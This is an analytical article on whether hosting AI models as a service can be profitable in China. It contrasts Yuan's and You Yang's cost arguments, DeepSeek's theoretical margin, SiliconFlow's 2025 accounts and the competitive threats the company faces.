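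But if no technical lead lasts, competitors will soon have equally good engines. They can then lower their prices too, and most of the benefit goes to customers. A host would have to keep improving its engine just to maintain its margin. SiliconFlow spent 209.2 million yuan on research and development in 2025, nearly four times its revenue.

Yuan's example also leaves out salaries, other costs, and how much of the machines' capacity customers are likely to use. Customers don't spread their requests evenly over the day, so a host that rents enough machines for the busiest hour pays for idle ones at night.

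### You Yang's objection

You Yang, the founder of Luchen Technology (潞晨科技), thought model as a service lost money in China. Luchen competed with SiliconFlow and had taken much the same route. With revenue of 77 million yuan in 2024, it was about ten times SiliconFlow's size, according to cnyes. It launched a DeepSeek-R1 service on Huawei's Ascend chips in early February 2025, and on 1 March it announced that it would end the service within a week. It gave no reason, but insiders blamed high running costs, according to TechNode's *Luchen Technology becomes first to drop DeepSeek API over cost concerns* (2025).

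You Yang had already published a calculation, which unwire.hk (2025) reports, for a host selling 100 billion tokens of R1's output a day at 16 yuan per million. The host would take in 48 million yuan a month. He estimated that the work would need about 4,000 H800 servers, costing 450 million yuan a month, so the host would lose about 400 million a month, and more users would increase the loss.

The day Luchen announced its withdrawal, DeepSeek published figures suggesting that serving its models could be profitable. Over 24 hours, V3 and R1 processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, The Decoder reports. DeepSeek put the cost at $87,072, assuming that each H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. That cost implies an average of 1,814 chips, or about 227 servers. At R1's prices, all those tokens would have earned $562,027, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek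 Day 6* (2025).

DeepSeek called the difference a theoretical profit margin of 545%, calculated as a percentage of cost. Companies usually state margin as a percentage of revenue, which would make it about 85%.

The two calculations differ mainly in how many tokens each server produces. In You's example, a server writes 25 million tokens a day, while DeepSeek's servers each wrote about 740 million, roughly 30 times as many. At DeepSeek's rate, the traffic in You's example would need about 135 servers, and the host would make a large profit. You's calculation also leaves out what customers pay for the tokens a model reads, which made up about a third of DeepSeek's theoretical revenue.

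You's estimate may still have been realistic for most hosts at the time. SiliconFlow, for one, did not yet have expert parallelism working.

DeepSeek's figure was far from an actual profit. The company calculated it as if customers had paid R1's rates for every token, but its website and app were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and customers got a discount at night. The costs covered only inference, as Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) points out, so they excluded the research that produced the models.

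You objected that DeepSeek's own website and app kept its machines busy, which a host selling to other companies can't count on. He said such a host needs spare computing power equal to five times what it uses. With that much spare capacity, DeepSeek's daily cost would have been about $522,000, almost as much as its theoretical revenue. DeepSeek could also move chips to research and training when demand fell at night, while a company that only runs models has less use for chips at those hours.

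You's reserve would mean an average utilization of about 17%, while Yuan needs 30% to 40%. The two therefore disagree partly about software and partly about demand. DeepSeek's results support Yuan on software but don't settle the question of demand. DeepSeek's supporters attacked You online, and he deleted his remarks and apologized. Yuan does not seem to have replied to him directly.

### What SiliconFlow's accounts show

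SiliconFlow's own results for 2025 look more like You's prediction than Yuan's example. According to its listing application, its revenue rose to 55.3 million yuan from 7.3 million in 2024, but the direct cost of providing its services was 68.6 million. Computing power accounted for 59.6 million of that, more than the company's entire revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 39.4% to minus 24.0%.

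The two halves of the business did very differently. Ma Qiong (2026), in *硅基流动冲刺港股*, an article for the business outlet 子弹财经, gives their margins:

| Business | 2025 revenue (million yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | 29.3 | −119% |
| Software in customers' own data centres | 26.1 | 82.5% |
| Total | 55.3 | −24.0% |

Yuan's company, SiliconFlow, made its gross profit by installing software on customers' machines in the same year that he was calling AI cloud services the best business. These customers provide their own chips, so SiliconFlow loses nothing when the chips are idle. It had only 20 such customers in 2025, eight fewer than the year before, but they paid an average of 1.3 million yuan each.

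The public cloud spent about 2.2 yuan for every yuan it earned. If its machines could earn as much as those in Yuan's example, that would imply a utilization of only 14% to 18%. This is a rough illustration, since low prices or slow machines could have caused the same loss.

SiliconFlow attributes its loss to renting a lot of computing power that customers are only gradually filling. Wang Xiaojuan (2026), in *中国最大的独立生态词元供应商硅基流动递表港交所*, similarly writes that the company had to rent capacity ahead of demand while its public cloud was expanding quickly. That is consistent with Yuan's emphasis on full machines, but the company still has to show that it would make money if the machines were full.

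The company told 子弹财经 that its losses come mainly from the pay-by-token service for small and medium-sized users, and called those losses "strategic". It said dedicated instances, where the company reserves chips for one customer, make a gross profit. Many of these customers pay a fixed fee, so they bear the cost of unused capacity. Dedicated instances brought in 15.0 million yuan in 2025 and the pay-by-token service 14.3 million. If dedicated instances already made a gross profit that year, the pay-by-token service must have cost at least 3.4 yuan for every yuan it brought in.

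Even these figures leave out much of the computing power SiliconFlow gave away. It spent 54.2 million yuan on vouchers for free tokens in 2025, nearly as much as its revenue, and counted this as a marketing expense. If it had counted them as a direct cost, its gross margin would have been about minus 122%.

The vouchers attracted many people who never paid. About 5.5 million people used the pay-by-token service in 2025, but only 716,000 of them, or 13%, bought anything. These customers brought in an average of about 20 yuan each.

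SiliconFlow also told 子弹财经 that the whole company can break even if the pay-by-token losses keep shrinking. Its 2025 accounts don't support this. Research, marketing and administration cost 314.8 million yuan that year, so the company would have made a large loss even if the pay-by-token service had covered its direct costs. Its net loss was 345.5 million yuan, or 187.1 million excluding share-based pay and an accounting charge for interest on investors' redemption rights. To break even, it needs far more revenue at a good margin.

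### Demand and prices in 2026

SiliconFlow's users became more willing to pay in 2026. In the first four months, 643,000 of the 1.45 million users of its pay-by-token service (44%) bought credit. Wang reports that revenue abroad rose to more than a million dollars a month. That is over three times what the company earned abroad in all of 2025.

SiliconFlow expects its 2026 revenue to reach HK$250 million (about 216 million yuan by Ma's conversion), the threshold at which the Hong Kong exchange would no longer consider it a pre-commercial company. Revenue would have to nearly quadruple. That would show strong demand, but the gross margin turned negative in 2025 even though revenue rose more than sevenfold.

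By March 2026, demand for AI in China had outgrown capacity. DeepSeek's chatbot was down for more than ten hours that month, and Chinese AI companies were limiting their services and raising prices, according to Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China's AI Demand Surge* (2026). One cause of the shortage was the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, which carry out long tasks and use many tokens. Such a shortage helps a host that has already rented its machines, because it can sell all their capacity without cutting prices.

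The benefit to the host doesn't last if it then has to pay more for additional machines. SiliconFlow warns investors that it may be unable to pass higher computing costs on to customers, especially large ones with more bargaining power.

Some prices kept falling. In June 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4 Pro by three quarters, Ma reports. In Yuan's example, even fully used machines would be unprofitable after a cut that deep unless they produced more tokens. The smaller V4 Flash costs $0.27 per million output tokens, according to Simon Willison's *34 posts tagged “deepseek”*, about an eighth of what DeepSeek charged for R1 in early 2025. Flash is cheaper to run because it is less than half R1's size, but other companies that host it get the same saving.

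SiliconFlow's new 60-month agreement for computing power protects the company against shortages. But if the agreement fixes the rent and token prices keep falling, the company will have to keep the machines busier every year to cover their cost.

Investors have given SiliconFlow time to try to make money. On 20 September 2026 the company announced another funding round and said it had raised nearly 2.9 billion yuan that year. Caixin's *模型服务商硅基流动完成近9亿元新融资 年内累计融资近29亿元* (2026) estimated the new round at 800 to 900 million yuan. The year's total is uncertain because the company had announced in June that it had raised more than two billion yuan, but Ma found only 1.26 billion in the two latest rounds described in the listing application.

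Even the lower figure is large compared with the 14.8 million yuan a month that SiliconFlow was using up in 2025. The June round valued the company at 7.74 billion yuan, about 140 times its 2025 revenue. Investors who paid that price expect the business to become much larger and more profitable.

### Who could squeeze out the middle layer

SiliconFlow supplies 1.5% of China's tokens, making it the largest independent supplier, meaning one not tied to a single company's cloud or models. In the first half of 2025, ByteDance's Volcano Engine had 49.2% of the public cloud market for hosted models, Alibaba 27% and Baidu 17%, according to IDC figures that Ma cites. SiliconFlow ranked fourth by tokens in 2025 but was not among IDC's five largest providers by revenue, as The Bamboo Works notes.

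The market was also still small. IDC put 2025 revenue from public cloud MaaS at 3.07 billion yuan, or roughly 1.6 yuan for every million tokens Chinese enterprises used.

Large cloud providers are probably the most serious threat to SiliconFlow. They can sell models together with storage, databases and security, often to companies that already have contracts with them. They can also sell tokens at a loss to attract customers for their other services, whereas tokens are half of SiliconFlow's business. Alibaba, SiliconFlow's largest institutional shareholder, is one of these competitors.

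Model makers have a different advantage because they know how a new model works before anyone else does and can have an engine ready when they release it. DeepSeek also has the money from its first outside funding round to expand its own service.

But companies that make models have struggled to make money too. Zhipu's adjusted loss grew to 2.5 billion yuan, and MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Zhipu's revenue for 2025 was 724 million yuan, Huanqiu reports. These companies lose much more than SiliconFlow because they also pay for training. That supports Yuan's preference for hosting models over making them, but only in that hosting loses less money.

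Chipmakers could write their own inference software and offer it with their hardware, but for now some of them pay for help. SiliconFlow's second-largest customer in 2025 paid it 7.1 million yuan, mainly to adapt models to AI chips. That customer belongs to a group that also rents computing power to SiliconFlow. A chipmaker has little reason to make models run well on a rival's chips, so customers who own several kinds of chips still need someone else to do it.

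A SiliconFlow executive said in 2025 that the company focuses on work the large companies don't want or can't do economically, such as tuning models for Chinese chips and installing them in customers' own data centres. The Bamboo Works thinks SiliconFlow can best protect its margins by building its software into customers' systems. SiliconFlow's accounts so far support that advice, but following it would move the company back towards selling infrastructure software, the business in which OneFlow failed.
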